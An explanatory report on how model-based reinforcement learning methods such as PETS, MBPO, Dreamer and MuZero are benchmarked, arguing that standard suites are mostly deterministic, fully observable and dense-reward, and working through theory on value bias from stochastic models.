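# How model-based reinforcement learning is tested: deterministic, fully observable, dense-reward benchmarks and what they leave unknown

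## Model-based reinforcement learning and the properties of a test

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict what its environment will do next, and it uses these predictions to choose actions or to practise away from the real system. Model-free methods learn only from real experience. The main attraction of a model is that the agent needs less data, since trials on a physical machine are slow and expensive. On a simulated running task, the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) needed an eighth as many samples as one strong model-free learner and a 125th as many as another.

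Researchers compare model-based reinforcement learning methods mostly in simulators. The usual ones have little randomness, let the agent observe nearly everything that matters, and give a reward at almost every step. A high score in these simulators does not show how well the same method would cope with gusts of wind, a blind spot, or a reward that comes only on success.

### The decision process

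The agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward (a single number) and the next state. It uses the record of these steps to improve its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe this as the basic cycle of most reinforcement learning algorithms.

Formally, the agent faces a Markov decision process, which has five parts. In one example, simplified from an exercise in the same textbook, a drone has to fly from the bottom-left corner of a five-by-five grid to the top-right corner.

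- **States:** the 25 cells.
- **Actions:** up, down, left, right.
- **Transition probabilities**, $p(s' \mid s, a)$: the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. In still air the intended cell has probability 1, and a move off the edge leaves the drone where it is.
- **Reward**, $R(s, a)$: 1 for the move that reaches the goal, which ends the flight, and 0 for every other move.
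- **Discount**, $\gamma$: a factor, usually a little below 1, that shrinks a reward for each step of waiting. Here it is 0.9.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, list one more component, the distribution of the first state. In the drone example, the first state is always the same cell.

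The agent's aim is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. The shortest flight takes eight moves and the reward arrives with the last of them, so the starting corner is worth $0.9^7$, about 0.48, while a cell beside the goal is worth 1. A function that gives every state such a worth is a value function. The best possible one satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big)$$

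The value of a state is the expected total reward, immediate and future, from its best action. An agent that knows the value of every state and the transition probabilities can choose the best of its four moves by looking only one step ahead.

### Four uses of a learned model

A model-based method estimates the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know at the start. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that a world model in this field usually means a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. For the drone, a table of counts would be enough. The estimated chance that a move from one cell leads to another is the number of times it did so divided by the number of times it was tried. In still air, trying each of the four moves once in each of the 24 cells other than the goal fills the table with correct entries in 96 tries. When there are too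 many states to list, neural networks replace the table. Algorithms differ more in how they use the model than in how they learn it.

The most direct way to use a learned model is to plan afresh at every step. PETS, the algorithm of Chua and colleagues, samples many candidate action sequences, runs each one through the model, scores it by the predicted rewards along the way and shifts its sampling towards the sequences that scored best. It then executes only the first action of the best sequence and plans again from the state the system actually reaches. The model is an ensemble of five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the data. PETS doesn't learn a policy, a value function or a reward model, and its planner calculates rewards from a formula that the designers supply. Moerland and colleagues would call this planning over a learned model and reserve "model-based reinforcement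 learning" for algorithms that also learn a policy or value function for the whole state space, but the term is commonly used more broadly.

A planner of this kind ignores whatever lies beyond its horizon. If the drone's planner compares sequences of three moves, all 64 of them score zero at the starting corner, because the goal is eight moves away. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, kept the replanning and added a learned value for everything past the horizon $H$, so that a candidate's score becomes

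$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \hat{R}(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H \hat{Q}(z_H, a_H)$$

Here $z$ is a compact internal code for the state, $\hat{R}$ is the reward model and $\hat{Q}$ estimates the total future reward after taking an action. The model learns to predict only the next code, the reward and the value, and it never reconstructs the observation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control.

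Another family of methods leaves the choice of actions to a model-free learner and uses the model to generate extra training data. The idea goes back to Dyna, from the early 1990s. Its modern form is MBPO, which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* and built around soft actor-critic, a standard model-free learner. MBPO picks a state that the agent visited, lets the model continue from there for $k$ steps under the current policy, and stores the predicted steps as training data. The rollouts stay short because each prediction feeds the next and errors accumulate. Janner and colleagues derived a bound on the gap between predicted and real reward, and taken literally it is tightest at $k = 0$, which means not using the model at all. The bound favored a positive $k$ only after they measured how well their models carried over to new policies and put that smaller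 error into it.

Dreamer goes further and trains the policy inside the model. The third version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), uses a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step and predicts the next compact representation, the reward and whether the episode continues. The agent generates imagined rollouts with a horizon of 16 steps, starting from states in its stored experience. The policy network, or actor, learns only from these rollouts. The value network, or critic, learns mainly from them but also from replayed real sequences. When Dreamer acts, the policy network picks the action directly, without planning.

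MuZero returns to lookahead. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained its model to predict only the reward, the value, and the policy that a search would produce. The model's internal state need not resemble the real one. If the drone had a camera as well as its coordinates, a MuZero model could discard the colour of the ground, because the training objective does not require it to keep details that affect none of these quantities, now or after further moves. To choose a move, the algorithm builds a tree of possible futures inside the model, simulating 800 continuations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. The model's dynamics are deterministic, and Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions to future work.

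### Randomness

An environment is deterministic if the same state and action always lead to the same next state, and stochastic if they can lead to different ones. Gammelli and colleagues represent a stochastic environment by making the next state depend on a random disturbance as well as the current state and action. For the drone, the disturbance is wind. Suppose that with probability 0.2 a gust overrides the command and pushes the drone in one of the four directions at random. The drone then makes the intended move with probability 0.85 and each of the other three with probability 0.05. An eight-move plan from the starting corner goes exactly as written about 27% of the time, so the drone has to choose its moves based on its current position.

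Wind also changes the kind of model needed. Moerland and colleagues point out that a network trained to output a single prediction by minimising squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. For the command "right", that average is 0.8 of a cell to the right, where the drone never ends up.

An environment with random starting positions can still have deterministic dynamics. If the drone begins in a random cell, in still air, a single memorised sequence of moves no longer works, so the agent must learn what to do across the whole map. But every move still has one outcome, and the same 96 tries give a perfect model. The word "stochastic" can obscure this distinction. Farama, the foundation that maintains Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym package of test environments, describes its simulated robot tasks as "stochastic in terms of their initial state", although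 their dynamics can be deterministic.

Chance in the environment can also be confused with ignorance about it. Suppose the agent has tried "right" three times in some cell and the drone went right each time. Three in a row is certain in still air and happens 61% of the time in the wind, so the agent cannot tell the two maps apart from three tries. With more tries it can, but the outcome of each move in the wind stays random. Statisticians call the uncertainty that more data can remove epistemic and the permanent kind aleatoric. PETS handles the two separately. Each of its five networks outputs a probability distribution, which covers chance, and disagreement among the networks reveals where data are scarce. Chua and colleagues explain that the separation matters for exploration, because an agent that seeks out unpredictable outcomes may keep returning to a noisy spot where there is nothing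 left to learn. It also matters for interpreting test results, because uncertainty estimates can help on a task with no randomness when data are scarce early in training. Success on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a method copes with real randomness.

### What the agent can observe

A task is partially observable when the current observation is not enough to determine the environment's state. If the drone has no coordinates, only a sensor that reports which of the four neighbouring cells lie off the map, all nine interior cells produce the same blank reading. Moving right leads to another blank reading from six of them and to "edge on the right" from the other three. If the drone visits the nine cells equally often, a model that uses only the current reading would predict a blank reading with probability 2/3 and an edge with probability 1/3, even though there is no wind and the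 drone's movement is not random.

Hidden information therefore looks like chance, but it has a different remedy. Moerland and colleagues point out that noise in the transitions remains whatever the agent does, while earlier observations can supply part of what the current one lacks. For example, a drone that knows it started in the corner can count its moves and work out exactly where it is. Moerland and colleagues list several ways to add this kind of memory: using the last few observations together as input, keeping an explicit probability distribution over states, using a recurrent network as Dreamer does, or attaching an external memory. The problem is harder when noise and hidden information combine, because with both wind and the poor sensor, the drone's count of its moves drifts away from its true position.

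An image can contain all the information an agent needs, but it is harder to learn from because the agent must first work out which pixels matter. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) lists the same simulated tasks in two forms. When the task is balancing a pole on a cart, the agent receives either 5 numbers or a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, which is 21,168 numbers. A picture of the drone's whole map, taken from above, shows its position as surely as the two coordinates do. A single frame does not show speed, so one picture of the pole gives its angle but not which way it is falling. A few consecutive frames supply the missing information. A short list of numbers can also be incomplete, as the drone's edge sensor shows.

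### How often reward comes

Reward is dense if it comes at nearly every step, semi-sparse if it comes at a few stages, and sparse if it comes only on success. The drone's original task has sparse reward. A dense version would give a reward of 1 for each move that brings the drone closer to the goal and −1 for each move away. In a semi-sparse version, the drone would collect a parcel in one corner and deliver it to another, with a reward at each stop.

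The sparse version is hard because every recorded reward is zero until a flight reaches the goal, and a reward model that predicts zero everywhere fits those data perfectly. Of the 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves, 70 reach the goal, so random flying reaches it in eight moves about once in 940 attempts. On a ten-by-ten map, the shortest flight takes 18 moves, and the chance of reaching the goal at random in that many moves falls to about one in 1.4 million.

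Textbooks often discuss sparse and delayed reward together, and chess, where the result comes only at the end, has both. But either can occur without the other. If the drone's dense reward arrives five moves late, the drone still receives a reward at almost every step, but each reward is for an earlier move. The difficulty is then credit assignment, or working out which action produced which reward. The delay also breaks the Markov property unless the state includes the last five moves, so it introduces hidden information too. A drone that starts next to the goal has a sparse reward with no delay, because the one move that reaches the goal is rewarded immediately.

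Dense rewards can also be misleading. If the rewards stay dense but walls block the upper and right-hand sides of the centre cell, a drone that heads straight for the goal may reach the centre with 4 points and get stuck there, because bumping into a wall earns nothing and every open move loses a point. Leaving is still the right choice, since the detour is worth about 2.7 from that cell and hovering is worth 0. A learner that goes by immediate reward stays put, even though any inventory would list the task as dense-reward.

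### Three benchmark suites

Three collections of tasks dominate the comparisons. One is OpenAI Gym's MuJoCo tasks, named after the physics engine they run on. The Gymnasium version has eleven, and in each the agent moves a simulated body by applying forces at its joints. Hundreds, if not thousands, of papers have used these tasks, according to Farama's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*.

The DeepMind Control Suite runs on the same engine, and *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) describes its tasks as having a standardised structure and rewards on a common scale. Episodes last 1,000 steps and scores always fall between 0 and 1,000, which makes results comparable across tasks, according to *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021).

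Atari 100k allows an agent 100,000 decisions, about two hours of play, in each of 26 Atari video games, with the screen as input. Researchers usually report human-normalised scores: the agent's score minus a random player's, divided by a human's score minus a random player's. On this scale, 0 is random play and 1 is human level.

Half Cheetah, the Gym task that PETS learned with so little data, shows the three properties in practice. According to Farama's *Half Cheetah*, the agent controls a flat, two-legged body and receives a reward at every step, equal to its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, so the reward is dense. The agent observes 17 numbers, the positions and velocities of the body's parts. The default settings leave out how far the cheetah has run, but on level ground neither the next movement nor the reward depends on that, so the agent still observes everything it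 needs. The only randomness is a small variation in the starting pose and velocities. After that, the task is deterministic, because the physics engine computes each state from the previous state and the agent's action.

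## What published studies tested, and why

Half Cheetah is easy in all three respects, since it is deterministic, fully observable and has dense rewards, so it matters how many model-based methods were tested only on tasks like it. The table below lists the tasks on which developers reported results for twelve well-known algorithms published from 2011 to 2024.

Seven of the twelve have not come up earlier in this report. PILCO models its environment with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that needs little data but scales poorly to large problems. World Models combines an image compressor with a recurrent network. PlaNet, the forerunner of Dreamer, plans its actions instead of learning a policy. SimPLe, which Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, learns to predict the next frame of a video game and trains a policy inside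 the predicted game. EfficientZero adapts MuZero to learn from small amounts of data. STORM builds its world model from a transformer, the network type behind language models, and DIAMOND builds one from a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators.

| Algorithm | Test tasks | Randomness | What the agent sees | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PILCO (2011) | Small control tasks such as cart-pole | Little | Full state | Dense |
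| World Models (2018) | A car-racing game and a Doom level | Random tracks, random enemy fire | Images of part of the scene | Dense |
| PETS (2018) | Four simulated control tasks | Little in the main tests | Full state | Dense, from a given formula |
| PlaNet (2018) | Six Control Suite tasks | Starting states | Images; in one task the cart can leave the frame | Mostly dense |
| SimPLe (2019) | Atari 100k | Deterministic games; an extra run with sticky actions | Last four frames | Mostly dense |
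| MBPO (2019) | MuJoCo tasks such as Hopper and Ant | Starting states | Full state | Dense |
| MuZero (2019) | 57 Atari games, Go, chess, shogi | Deterministic games | Recent frames, or the whole board | Mixed in Atari; only at the end in board games |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Atari 100k, three Control Suite tasks | Deterministic games | Recent frames | Mostly dense |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Over 150 tasks, including Atari, Control Suite, BSuite, DMLab, Minecraft | From none to a great deal | From full state to first-person views | From dense to sparse |
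| STORM (2023) | Atari 100k | Deterministic games | Recent frames | Mostly dense |
| TD-MPC2 (2023) | 104 control tasks from four suites | Mostly starting states | Mostly full state | Mostly dense |
| DIAMOND (2024) | Atari 100k | Deterministic games | Recent frames | Mostly dense |

The claim that developers tested only in easy settings holds for three of the twelve algorithms: PILCO, MBPO and, in its main comparisons, PETS. Developers tested six others (PlaNet, SimPLe, EfficientZero, STORM, TD-MPC2 and DIAMOND) mostly in easy settings, using suites that include a handful of harder tasks. They tested MuZero, World Models and DreamerV3 on whole groups of tasks that are hard in at least one way.

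These twelve methods are prominent, so they may not represent the field. *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (Plaat, Kosters and Preuss, 2020) lists a main test application for 29 methods. In 25 of these, the agent learns how its environment behaves instead of receiving the rules. Of those 25, twelve were tested mainly on pendulums or simulated bodies, five on Atari games, six on mazes and box-pushing puzzles, one on car racing and one on moving objects with a robot arm. (This count moves one method, GATS, from Half Cheetah to Atari, because Kaiser and colleagues report that its developers used five Atari games.) Rare rewards are most likely in the mazes and puzzles, but the survey's one-word labels don't show how often each one gives a reward.

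### How easy the standard suites are

Most of the determinism comes from the software. Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the Atari and OpenAI Gym tasks as mainly deterministic. They also note that there is little to model, because the original code of some Atari games takes up less than 100 kilobytes and the core of the MuJoCo physics engine about one megabyte. When they trained model-free agents on MuJoCo tasks from camera images, they found that the policies didn't use the images at all. A policy can succeed that way only if the same sequence of actions works nearly every time.

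Observability is harder to classify. In their paper on *POPGym*, a set of tasks that require memory, Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023) class Gym's classic control tasks as fully observable and most Atari games as fully or nearly fully observable. Some of the Atari games qualify only when the agent sees four frames at once. Even Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, displays the player's score and inventory on screen.

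Four frames are not always enough, however. Kaiser and colleagues give the example of Kung Fu Master, where the screen always looks the same after the player defeats a group of opponents, but the next group varies. Although the emulator's memory determines which opponents come next, an agent that sees only the screen cannot predict them, so the deterministic game looks random to the agent. Kaiser and colleagues therefore gave SimPLe a model that can sample different futures. Atari is thus a mild, unintended test of hidden information.

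### The exceptions

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on by far the widest range of benchmarks. These included DMLab, a set of three-dimensional games in which the agent has only a first-person view, and BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks that each test one skill, such as memory, exploration or coping with noise. They also included Minecraft, where the world differs in every episode, the agent sees only what is in front of it, and reward comes at a few milestones on the way to finding a diamond. Minecraft is the clearest case in the table of a task that is hard in all three ways. BSuite tests memory less thoroughly than its description suggests, because Morad and colleagues count only two partially observable tasks in it.

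World Models is a less obvious exception. In its Doom level, monsters throw fireballs at random and the agent sees the room only from its own position, so the task has both randomness and hidden information. But the agent earns a point for every step it survives, and Kaiser and colleagues write that random play is enough to fully explore both environments used in World Models.

MuZero's board games have very sparse rewards, given only when the game ends, but they differ greatly from the drone's flight to a distant corner. MuZero learns by playing against itself, so the two sides are always about equally strong, and one of them wins any game that isn't drawn. Even a beginner therefore gets useful rewards from the start. Plaat and colleagues describe self-play as a natural curriculum, in which the opponent improves along with the learner. A robot trying to open a door has no such opponent,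 so success at Go is poor evidence of how well a method handles rare rewards in single-agent tasks.

The standard suites contain a few sparse-reward tasks. The DeepMind Control Suite includes a task that gives reward only while a ball is in a cup, and versions of cart-pole and acrobot that give reward only when the pole or the arm is near its target. Atari 100k includes Freeway and Private Eye. Since developers usually report an average over the whole suite, an algorithm can fail at all of these tasks and still have a good average score.

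### A suite built for model-based methods

In *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2019) wrote that model-based methods were hard to compare because researchers often tested on environments they had designed themselves, or changed the rewards, observations or episode length of standard ones. To create a common benchmark, Wang and colleagues adapted 18 environments from OpenAI Gym and ran 11 model-based and four model-free algorithms on them. They used 200,000 steps and four seeds per task, and searched for each algorithm's best settings separately.

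The environments were designed to satisfy assumptions common in model-based methods. The most important was that the agent knows the reward function and that the function is differentiable, so an algorithm can follow its slope uphill. Two older methods in the comparison needed this: iLQG, a controller that approximates the reward as quadratic and the dynamics as linear at each step, and guided policy search, which trains a neural network to imitate such controllers. A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else is flat nearly everywhere, so it gives these methods no slope to follow.

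Wang and colleagues therefore rewrote the rewards, and the rewriting made sparse tasks dense. Mountain Car is a car in a valley whose engine is too weak to climb straight out, and Acrobot is a hanging two-link arm that has to swing its tip up to a given height. In the usual Gym versions, the agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the goal. Every failed attempt of the same length therefore scores the same, and the agent learns nothing from the reward until its first success. In the new versions, the reward at each step was the car's position and the height of the arm's tip:

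$$R_{\text{car}} = x_t \qquad\qquad R_{\text{arm}} = -\cos\theta_{1,t} - \cos(\theta_{1,t} + \theta_{2,t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the position of the car along the track, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the angles of the two joints. Wang and colleagues also moved a velocity sensor on the simulated swimmer because no algorithm could solve the original task, which they kept for reference. Apart from a side study that added noise to observations and actions, the suite was deterministic after the starting state, and the agent observed nearly the full state.

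Even so, Mountain Car defeated the planners. These are some of the average scores over 200-step episodes:

| Method | Mountain Car | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −105.1 | −374.5 |
| iLQG, true dynamics | −55.9 | −195.5 |
| Cross-entropy planner, true dynamics | −58.0 | 13.9 |
| Random-shooting planner, true dynamics | −68.5 | 2.5 |
| PETS, learned model | −57.9 | 12.5 |
| SLBO, learned model and learned policy | 44.1 | −75.6 |
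| Soft actor-critic, model-free | 52.6 | −52.9 |
| TD3, model-free | −60.0 | −64.3 |

The random-shooting planner tries random action sequences and keeps the best one. The cross-entropy planner searches the way PETS does. In the three rows marked "true dynamics", the planner used the simulator as its model, so prediction errors cannot explain their results.

Dividing by 200 gives the car's average position, which shows roughly where it spent its time. On Gym's track, the valley floor is at about −0.5 and the goal at about 0.5. Random actions averaged −0.53, near the valley floor. The planners with true dynamics averaged between −0.28 and −0.34, consistent with a car that drives at the right-hand slope, stalls partway up and stays there. Soft actor-critic averaged 0.26, including the time it needed to build up speed.

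To escape, the car must first reverse up the left-hand slope, and every step to the left lowers the reward. The dense reward therefore leads into a dead end, as it does on the walled drone map. A longer lookahead should help in principle, and Wang and colleagues tried horizons of up to 100 steps for these planners. But the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, and a random sequence of pushes seldom holds one direction long enough to build momentum. The planners probably fail as much because of how they search as because of how far they look ahead.

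TD3 got stuck too, although it is model-free, while SLBO, a model-based method that trains a policy on imagined rollouts, came close to soft actor-critic. On Acrobot, where Wang and colleagues had made the reward dense in the same way, PETS and two of the three planners given the true dynamics beat every model-free method. Each score comes from only four seeds, so the small differences mean little, but the gap between −58 and 53 is far larger than the spread between runs of either method.

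None of the later algorithms in the table above relied on this suite. MBPO appeared in the same year, and Janner and colleagues tested it on the full-length MuJoCo tasks that model-free researchers already used. The agent had to learn the reward function. Since then, developers have mostly used general suites: the DeepMind Control Suite, Atari 100k and, for robot arms, Meta-World, one of the four suites used to test TD-MPC2. In these later tests, agents were no longer given the reward function, but the rewards were still dense.

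### How the Atari 100k games came to be chosen

Atari 100k comes from the SimPLe experiments. Kaiser and colleagues write in the main text that they chose the 26 games because existing model-free algorithms could solve them. A footnote gives a more specific criterion. For the final evaluation, they kept the games in which SimPLe or Rainbow, a strong model-free algorithm, did better than random play within 100,000 steps.

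They thus chose the games based on the results. A game could not enter the benchmark if neither algorithm learned anything in two hours, which excluded most games where a random player almost never scores. For example, Gravitar, often classed as a hard exploration game, is not among the 26. SimPLe scored 173 points on it and Rainbow 231, against 227 for random play. The 36 games for which Kaiser and colleagues print scores do not include Pitfall, Venture or Montezuma's Revenge, the usual example of a hard exploration game.

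Two games with rare rewards did pass the test. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road and earns a point only when it reaches the other side. Cars keep knocking it back, so random play scores 0. Rainbow scored 0.1 and SimPLe 16.7, against about 30 for a human, so Freeway passed because the model-based method itself had learned it. Kaiser and colleagues explain that the model can capture a rare crossing and let the policy practise it many times. SimPLe still failed in some runs. In one, the chicken learned to walk up to the second lane and wait there to be hit. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that in such runs the policy stopped exploring too early, which left the model with too little data to support further exploration.

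Applying the footnote's rule to the published scores does not give exactly the benchmark's list of games. The benchmark includes Private Eye, although SimPLe averaged 35 points there, against 27 for random play and 69,571 for a human. It leaves out Yars' Revenge, where SimPLe scored 5,664 against 3,121 for random play. Private Eye may have stayed in because a variant of SimPLe with shorter imagined rollouts averaged 1,334 on it, thanks largely to one lucky run.

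The rule also depended on the algorithms available at the time. After the first version of the SimPLe paper, other researchers retuned Rainbow for small amounts of data, and Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge that it then beat SimPLe on 13 of the 26 games and lost on the other 13. Some of the ten rejected games might have qualified if the selection had used the retuned Rainbow. Researchers have kept the same list, so they still test an algorithm from 2024 on games chosen for what two algorithms could learn in 2019. The selection removed most of the hard exploration games, but not all of them.

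### Why researchers chose these tasks

Some of the reasons are on record, and others have to be inferred from how the methods work.

**Known reward functions.** The need for a known reward function is a well-documented reason for the early methods' choice of tasks. PETS is given its reward formula, so Chua and colleagues store states and actions as training data but no rewards. This may have favoured dense-reward tasks, but that is an inference. A planner that samples action sequences could use a formula that gives reward only at the goal, but nearly all its candidate sequences would then score zero, as they did for the drone that planned three moves ahead. Speed and distance are also much easier to write as formulas than "the shirt is folded". The need for a known reward function cannot explain more recent choices, because MBPO, MuZero, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 all learn the reward.

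The belief that rewards need little attention may have persisted from older planners. In their survey, Moerland and colleagues set the reward model aside because it predicts only one more number and is usually easier to learn than the dynamics. That is reasonable when the reward changes at every step, but not for the drone before its first success, when every recorded reward is zero.

Janner and colleagues report that some earlier work shortened the episodes of standard tasks to make modelling easier. The methods in that work started their rollouts from the beginning of the episode, so a shorter episode left less time for the model's errors to accumulate.

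Zhang and colleagues argue that shared simulators allow fair comparisons and easy replication, whereas robots cost so much to run and share that other groups can rarely repeat the work. Wang and colleagues built their suite for the same reason. Deterministic simulators make replication easier still, though neither group gives that as a reason for leaving out randomness. Habit probably also plays a part. Once dozens of methods have scores on Atari 100k, a new method without one is hard to compare with them, so its developers run the benchmark even if they care about something else.

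Model-based methods are meant to learn from little data, so their developers test them with little data. On sparse-reward tasks, a small budget can leave every method with a score of zero, so the benchmark cannot rank them. On the ten-by-ten map, for example, 100,000 moves give the drone about 5,500 random flights of 18 moves, with about a 0.4% chance that any of them reaches the goal. Developers therefore have a reason to leave such tasks out. Kaiser and colleagues document this kind of selection for Atari; for the other suites it is an inference.

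Training with a model can take far longer than training without one. On the simulated ant, Wang and colleagues trained PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, for 200,000 steps in about four minutes. MB-MPO, a model-based method that trains its policy to adapt to several learned models, took 55 hours. They stopped at 200,000 steps partly because some of the model-based algorithms would have taken impractically long to reach a million. SimPLe's model took about 32 milliseconds to generate a frame, 80 times as long as the Atari emulator. At that speed, the 15.2 million imagined steps in one run would take more than five days on one graphics processor, and Kaiser and colleagues made five runs per game.

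Harder benchmarks increase computing time further. Morad and colleagues estimate that partially observable environments often take ten times as long to learn as fully observable ones, and that training a single policy on popular three-dimensional memory benchmarks can take weeks on a graphics processor. A small laboratory could reasonably conclude that it lacks the computing power to run a slow learner on a slow benchmark. However, none of these researchers says that computing time led them to choose easier tasks.

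### The limits of an inventory

Counting the tasks in published tests shows that few of them give a single agent sparse rewards, and that few algorithms have been tested on randomness, hidden information and sparse rewards together. These counts are not enough to predict how an algorithm would score on tasks its developers left out. For example, SimPLe learned Freeway in some runs despite the game's sparse reward, and planners with a perfect model failed on Mountain Car despite its dense reward.

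The label "partially observable" can also mislead, because a good score on a task with that label isn't always evidence that the agent can remember anything. Morad and colleagues found that on certain navigation tasks, agents without memory did about as well as agents with it. An agent can explore many mazes by following the wall, and for that it needs to see only the wall beside it.

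## What theory says about randomness, hidden information and rare rewards

Theory can reveal some failures that an inventory of benchmarks does not, because they follow from an algorithm's design and appear in problems small enough to work through by hand.

### Fixed plans and coin flips

In a deterministic task with a known starting state, a deterministic policy produces the same sequence of states every time, so replaying its list of actions earns exactly the same reward. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) studies deterministic tasks partly for this reason. If an agent only has to learn a sequence of actions, a theory of its learning need not explain how a neural network handles unfamiliar states.

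Their algorithm, GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), builds a list of actions without learning to react to the screen. It tries each possible next action, plays at random to the end of the episode, and adds the action with the highest average total reward to the list. On deterministic versions of seven full-length Atari games, GORP beat both PPO and DQN, another standard model-free algorithm, in two games, and beat at least one of them in three more.

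Even one random event can make a fixed list of actions worse than a policy that responds to what the agent observes. Suppose the agent's first move leads to room A or room B with equal odds, and it must then go left or right. Going left in A or right in B gives a reward of 10, and the other choices give nothing. An agent that looks at the room before choosing gets 10 every time. An agent following a fixed plan has to commit to left or right before it knows the room, so it gets 5 on average.

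PETS and similar planners score fixed sequences but plan again after every step, so they would choose correctly once inside the room. They can still make the wrong choice about whether to enter. Suppose the agent can also leave at the start and collect a guaranteed reward of 7. The planner scores every sequence that enters a room at 5, so it leaves, although entering is worth 10 to an agent that will plan again inside. A learned value function, like the one in TD-MPC2, can correct this if the planner's horizon ends at the rooms, because each room is worth 10 to an agent that reacts to the room it is in.

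Search inside a deterministic model, such as MuZero's, has the same weakness. The model predicts only one state after the flip, and its best prediction of the reward for "left" there is the average, 5. Searching past the flip therefore finds nothing better than 5.

### The bias in MuZero's loss

Giving the model random outcomes could help, but it creates a problem with the loss that trains MuZero's model and value function together. For each recorded step, the loss is the squared difference between the value of the next state the model predicts and a target from the next state that really occurred. The target is the reward received there plus the discounted value of the state after it. If the model draws its outcomes at random, it may draw room A when the environment drew room B, and the loss then compares the value of room A with a target from room B.

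Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) proved in *λ-models* that this mismatch biases the value function even when the model is perfect. An example with two rooms shows why. Room A is now worth 10 and room B is worth 0, whatever the agent does there. Each room is equally likely, and the draws are independent.

| Real room | Model's room | Loss with the true values, 10 and 0 | Loss with both values at 5 |
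|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 25 |
| A | B | 100 | 25 |
| B | A | 100 | 25 |
| B | B | 0 | 25 |
| Average | | 50 | 25 |

The loss compares each room's value with 10 half the time and with 0 half the time, so the number that fits both best is 5. These wrong values give half the loss of the true ones, so training moves towards them.

In general, write $\hat V$ for the value of the model's draw and $Y$ for the real target. Because the draws are independent, the average loss splits into three terms:

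$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V - Y)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat V] - \mathbb{E}[Y]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat V) + \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

The first term is the error that training should remove, and the last does not depend on anything the agent learns. The middle term causes the bias, because it shrinks when the agent assigns similar values to all possible outcomes. The true values give 0 + 25 + 25 = 50, and the wrong ones give 0 + 0 + 25 = 25.

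*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the middle term also distorts the model. If the room values are fixed at 10 and 0 and A comes up 70% of the time, a correct model's draw differs from the environment's 42% of the time. Each mismatch adds a loss of 100, so the average loss is 42. A model that always predicts A is wrong only 30% of the time, so its average loss is 30. Training would therefore favor the second model, which has no randomness and puts the value of entering at 10 instead of 7.

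The 2025 paper corrects the loss by drawing several next states from the model, estimating how much their values vary, and subtracting the part of the loss due to that variance. This works because the unwanted variance comes from the model, which can generate as many samples as the algorithm needs. The older, related double-sampling problem is harder to fix because it requires a second sample from the real environment. In the 70% example, the corrected loss is lowest for the correct model.

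The correction only ensures that the average value is right. If the two rooms are equally likely, values of 10 and 0 now have the same loss as 5 and 5, or any other pair that averages 5. Voelcker and colleagues therefore advise using the corrected loss only to train the model, and training the value function with ordinary temporal-difference learning, which compares a state's value with the reward and next value that followed that same state.

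The bias does no harm if the model is deterministic, as in the published versions of MuZero and TD-MPC2, because the middle term is then zero. It also does little harm if chance barely affects value, as when a gust pushes the drone into one of two cells equally far from the goal. An agent can also play well despite the bias. Stochastic MuZero, a later version of MuZero that adds random outcomes to the model, plays backgammon very well even though, according to the 2025 paper, its developers did not adjust the loss for the change.

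A deterministic model can predict average values exactly even in a random environment. The 2023 paper proves this for one step ahead, provided that the states form a continuum without gaps and the functions involved are continuous. Some state then always has a value equal to the average. Two separate rooms worth 10 and 0 fail the condition, since no state worth 5 lies between them. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a benchmark of Atari games with added randomness, argue instead that a deterministic world model "will fail completely" when random events occur. The two claims concern different uses of a model, since the proof covers a model that only has to get the average value right, while Dreamer and MBPO train on sampled next states and need the whole distribution.

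To measure the bias, Voelcker and colleagues generated 16 random problems of 50 states each. In the moderately random version, each state led to one successor 75% of the time and to one of nine others the rest of the time. With a model large enough to represent the problem, MuZero's scheme had an average value error of 2.51. A method that trained its model on values but learned the values separately had an error of 0.0027. With no randomness, both errors were below 0.005. When the model was too small to represent deterministic transitions, its predictions stayed random and MuZero's errors grew again, which confirms that the bias depends on randomness in the model, not the environment.

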